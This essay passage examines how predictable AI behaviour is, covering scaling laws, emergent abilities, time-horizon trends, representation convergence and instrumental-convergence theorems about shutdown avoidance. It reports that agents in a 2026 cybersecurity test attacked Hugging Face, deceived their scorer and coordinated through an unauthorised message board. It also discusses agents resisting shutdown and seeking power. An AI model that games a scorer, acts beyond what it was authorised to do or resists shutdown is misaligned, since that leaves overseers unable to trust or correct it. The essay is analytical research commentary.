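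The forecasting studies largely support this. In every case that Chen and colleagues tested, the objective was to imitate the answers in a dataset, so the objective couldn't have helped their formula tell one case from another. The formula's success came entirely from the data, the models and the results of earlier runs. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning accounted for 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in how well it behaved on that question afterwards. To use this for prediction, they first had to see how the trained model answered other questions.

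The same results also show the limits of extra knowledge. The copies of BERT differed because of random choices during training, so a forecaster who knew everything except those choices could at best have given odds. She would also need records of similar cases, which are scarcest where she most needs them. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) reports that language models can predict much less about rewards and failed runs than about how the loss will fall, and notes that researchers seldom publish rewards or failed runs. Even with good records, a forecaster may be able to predict only the general kind of behaviour.

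In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the research nonprofit METR, found that the agents spent much of their effort learning how the test was scored and how to deceive the scorer. Researchers had long forecast that trained systems would take an interest in scoring, but not that many separate agents would pursue it together for days through an unauthorised message board.

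## General trends that may be predictable in AI

AI systems as a group may develop in predictable ways even if nobody can foresee the side effects of a particular training run. In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Collier objects that AI progress has followed "fairly predictable scaling laws" that play no part in the book's argument. Other researchers report that separately trained networks come to represent the world in similar ways. Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the book, also rely on the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will all want resources. These trends concern a system's abilities, internal form and goals respectively, so predicting one successfully is little evidence that the others can be predicted.

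### Training loss

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to small training runs and then use to predict larger ones. The most widely used form, according to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), is

L(N, D) = e + a/Nᵅ + b/Dᵝ

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the small runs. The constant e is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text, because even a perfect model can't always predict the next word.

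Suppose that e is 1.7, a is 400, b is 2,000, and α and β are both 1/3. A network with a billion weights and a trillion tokens of text would then have a loss of

1.7 + 400/1,000 + 2,000/10,000 = 2.3

Someone who had trained only small networks could work out how much better a larger one would do before paying to train it. For example, they might predict a loss of 2.1 with 8 billion weights and 2.0 with 64 billion. Developers usually calculate the loss by taking minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token, and averaging the results. A loss of 2.3 therefore corresponds to a typical probability of about 10 per cent, and a loss of 2.0 to about 13.5 per cent.

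According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), researchers made a forecast of this kind shortly after GPT-4's training began. They accurately predicted the model's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code, using only models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. This was a harder test than most of the biological ones because the outcome didn't exist yet, although OpenAI published the forecast only after it had succeeded.

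A forecast of loss leaves almost everything else about a model open, as the differences between the hundred copies of BERT showed.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Developers usually care more about which tasks a model will be able to do than about its loss. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic observed that loss fell smoothly as models grew, but particular abilities could appear abruptly. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 added three-digit numbers correctly about 80 per cent of the time, while the next largest usually failed.

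Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tasks. Suppose that a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets no credit unless every digit is right. If the model gets each digit right half the time, it will get the whole answer right with a probability of

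0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

or 3 per cent. If its accuracy per digit rises to 90 per cent, it will get 59 per cent of the answers right. Steady progress on single digits can therefore look like a sudden ability to add.

Someone who uses the model for accounts still needs the whole sum to be right, so the jump matters even if the scoring causes it. But if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about a task, a forecaster can predict the jump by tracking accuracy per digit and using it to calculate accuracy on whole sums. This doesn't work for every task. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from later research that well-chosen measures reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it.

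In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39 per cent) showed smooth improvement in scores as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, varied erratically, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

Lourie and colleagues also found that small choices could change the result. Researchers measure loss on a sample of text, and in one comparison the choice of sample determined which of two sets of training data seemed better for answering questions. Two research groups tested their models on ten of the same tasks, and the trends differed on three. In one of those three cases, this was because one group's models were too similar in loss to show any trend.

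The 39 per cent figure comes from one collection of models and tasks, so it isn't a general success rate. Lourie and colleagues accept that better techniques may make such forecasts more reliable. A developer can also make her forecasts more reliable by using the same training data for her next model. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes a 2025 finding that loss corresponds to ability as long as the data don't change, even when models differ in size and design.

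### Capability indices and time horizons

Progress looks much smoother when researchers combine many tasks, because an unexpectedly high result on one can offset an unexpectedly low result on another. The research institute Epoch AI combines many standard tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated from data up to December 2025 that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. Epoch's September 2026 page on the index's trend gives 14.

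OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. At 15 points a year, the best score 13 months later would be

150 + 15 × 13/12 ≈ 166

The actual best score in September 2026 was 167, which Epoch reported for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But Epoch had found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. Someone who assumed the earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year would have expected 159. A forecaster in early 2024 could have fitted a curve closely to the existing scores, but could not have known from it that the rate was about to change.

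METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives different doubling times for different periods. The table extends each trend for a year, starting from 320 minutes, METR's figure at the time for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

| Period METR fitted | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after a year |
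|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours |

All three trends imply that models will manage longer tasks, but the highest forecast is nearly five times the lowest. It may also be hard to tell which forecast was closest. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

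Expert judgement can also be unreliable. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Forecasters could correct for this error if it continues in the same direction, but they would then be relying on another trend to last.

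Two models with the same score on an index or the same time horizon could differ in how willing they are to deceive their users, so these measures don't describe what a model will do with its abilities. Collier thinks gradual progress matters for safety anyway, because it gives developers more than one chance to find and correct mistakes. She argues that the certainty in Yudkowsky and Soares's book depends on a sudden leap in ability, but Yudkowsky denies that it does. Gradual progress gives developers more time, but, as with the visiting aliens' checks, this helps only if problems show up early enough.

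### Similar representations in different networks

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation of that input, and gives similar lists to inputs it treats as alike. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it compared to Plato's ideal forms. It found that as vision models and language models grew larger, they agreed more with each other about which things are alike, although one type learns from images and the other from text. One explanation is that few ways of representing the world suit all the tasks a network has to do, much as optics allows few designs for a good eye.

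The numbers in the lists mean different things in different networks, so researchers compare each item's neighbours instead of the lists themselves. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model placed closest to it. They then found the ten other captions that a language model placed closest to the image's caption. If three of those captions belong to images among the ten, the pair scores 0.3. The similarity of the two models is the average score over all the pairs.

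Some later results support the hypothesis. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models represent meaning in a shared way that also reflects subtle distinctions people make. But Koepke, Zverev and colleagues showed in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that the agreement depends heavily on the number of images being compared. With 1,024 pairs, one vision model and one language model had an agreement score of 0.135, where chance would give about 0.01. With 15 million pairs, their score was 0.008.

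In a small collection, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision model might match a photo of a car to another car in the same pose, while the language model matches the photo's caption to a description of the same make. Collection size alone doesn't explain the drop, because pairs of vision models or pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

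Vision and language models still agree about broad categories. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 per cent of the collection as neighbours, instead of the nearest ten items, similarity between the models stayed about the same however large the collection was. Both types of model can therefore be expected to group cars together, but they will usually disagree about which cars are most alike.

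Researchers disagree about whether better language models are still becoming more like vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones didn't follow the earlier trend when ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the trend continues for newer models if the image captions are clean and informative enough, though vision and language models remain much less alike than two models of the same type. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) showed that a network's size can affect some similarity scores. Correcting for this removed most of the evidence that networks arrange their representations alike overall, but networks were still similar in which items they place close together.

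*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also argues that two networks with similar structure may not represent the same thing. Suppose two agents trained on CoinRun both have a component that is active near the coin at the right-hand end of the level. In each agent, the component might represent the coin, the end of the level, or either one. To find out which, researchers would have to see how the agents use it in other tasks.

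Some optimists think convergence extends to human values. The *IABIED Book Review* describes an argument called "alignment by default", in which concepts such as trees, people and fairness are natural abstractions, summaries so efficient that different learners tend to arrive at them. If human values are natural abstractions too, any sufficiently capable AI might pick them up as it learns about the world. A forecaster could then predict that an advanced system will have a concept of honesty, but not that it will be honest, since a model can understand a value without sharing it.

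### Common means to different ends

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this in 2012 into the instrumental convergence thesis. According to this thesis, certain means are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, a machine that makes paperclips and a machine that looks for a cancer cure could not continue their work if someone switched them off, so both would have a reason to prevent it.

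Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a theorem about part of this idea. In a simplified version of their example, an agent begins with three possible moves:

- Shutting down leads to one final state, S.
- Going left leads to one final state, L.
- Going right leads to a room where the agent can choose between two final states, R1 and R2.

The agent knows the reward in each final state and cares about nothing else. If the four rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are

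4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24

ways to assign them to the states. The agent always makes for the state with a reward of 4.

| First move | Assignments in which it is best | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 6 | 25% |
| Left | 6 | 25% |
| Right | 12 | 50% |

The agent avoids shutdown in three-quarters of the assignments, and it goes right more often than left because going right keeps two options open. The proof is that whenever shutting down is best, swapping the rewards of S and R1 makes going right best, so shutting down can't be best in more assignments than going right. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that, in the original example, at least three-quarters of the ways of rearranging any set of rewards favour avoiding shutdown. The share can be much higher when an agent has more options. If there were a thousand final states with different rewards and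 only one was shutdown, the agent would avoid shutdown in 99.9 per cent of the assignments.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only perfect optimisers in environments with a finite number of states. They add that developers try to choose good rewards, so some reward assignments are more likely than others. They suspect, but haven't proved, that perfect optimisers would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

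Assuming that an agent's goals are random is a way of representing ignorance about them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes this assumption explicit by defining a convergent goal as one that an agent with randomly generated final goals would probably pursue. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also imagines an agent with random desires, Sia. He finds that Sia is somewhat biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her current desires, and give her more options later. He thinks these biases give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

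One reason is that keeping options open often means leaving more to chance. Suppose Sia values each possible outcome at random between 0 and 1. She can shut down, which has one certain outcome, or stay on and later take the better of two others. Staying on is better two-thirds of the time. If each of the two later options is instead a coin toss between two outcomes, the figure falls to about 62 per cent, because the average of two values is less likely to be very high. Staying on is still more likely to be better in this example, but Gallow says he has no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular realistic decision.

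Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is controversial. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that a rational agent has no general reason to preserve its goals, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to pursue one of its goals.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that finding something useful is different from pursuing it regardless of the consequences. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. The argument for catastrophe requires AI systems to want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly points out that such scenarios usually assume an agent with one overriding goal, whereas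 people have several and compromise between them.

Thorstad also shows that Turner's result depends on how we count the states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it only does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 final states and the other moves lead to three, the agent should enter Dreamland in 97 per cent of the reward assignments. By this reasoning, developers could make AI safe by adding pointless states. One could avoid this conclusion by assuming that a sensible agent would value all the dream states about equally, but the original argument needs every assignment of rewards to be equally likely. Klurl's reasoning about the fleshlings had the same weakness.

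This is a strong objection to counting goals, but it doesn't affect Omohundro's basic point. An agent with an unfinished task usually has some reason to avoid being switched off, however we count the states. The strength of that reason depends on the agent's other goals, and Thorstad's evidence on this is weak. He asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. A model's answers in conversation are a poor guide to what an agent will do during a long task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, took drastic and unauthorised steps to learn how a test worked.

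Instrumental convergence gives a forecaster some reason to expect a capable, goal-directed system to protect its ability to act. It isn't enough to predict the system's final goals or how much harm it would accept.

### Predicting the outcome without knowing the goals

The *IABIED Book Review* at first finds it puzzling that Yudkowsky and Soares are so confident of disaster when they call an AI's preferences unpredictable. They answer that an end state can be easier to predict than the path to it. Anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner, even though nobody can predict every move it will make. The review also gives the example of a lottery, where someone with no idea what the winning number will be can still be almost sure that her ticket will lose.

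These examples show that Yudkowsky and Soares aren't contradicting themselves. But both predictions depend on what we already know. We know that the chess program is trying to win and has beaten many players before, and that the lottery gives every number the same chance. To be as confident about AI, Yudkowsky and Soares need to know something comparable about which goals training tends to produce.

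Klurl's formula, k / (k + n), gives the probability of a goal that training makes k times as likely as each of its n rivals, but the value of k is missing. If one goal would be safe for humanity and a million others would not, the safe goal has a probability of about one in a million when training favours none of them, and one-half when training makes it a million times as likely as each rival.

The critic of the tiger example argued that counting possibilities is a poor way to predict what training will find. The *IABIED Book Review* gives the example of fitting curves to data. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and almost all of them predict new points badly, yet large networks often do well on new data. Training can therefore make some outcomes far more likely than others, but those outcomes are not necessarily the goals developers intend, as the agents that ran past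 the coin showed.

The prediction of disaster also requires that AI systems with almost any other goal take what humans need to live. Thorstad disputes this strong version of instrumental convergence. Someone who is 70 per cent confident that the goals would be unsafe, and equally confident that unsafe goals would lead to extinction, should put the probability of extinction by this route at only 49 per cent, given that someone builds such a system.

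Predicting only the end state also makes a theory hard to test. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, quoted in the review, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no testable predictions about AI systems in the near future. Anyone can test the prediction that a chess program will win by playing another game, but nobody could safely run the equivalent experiment with a superintelligence. Someone who expects disaster could still commit to predictions about weaker systems, such as how often they will resist shutdown in tests and whether that will increase with their abilities.
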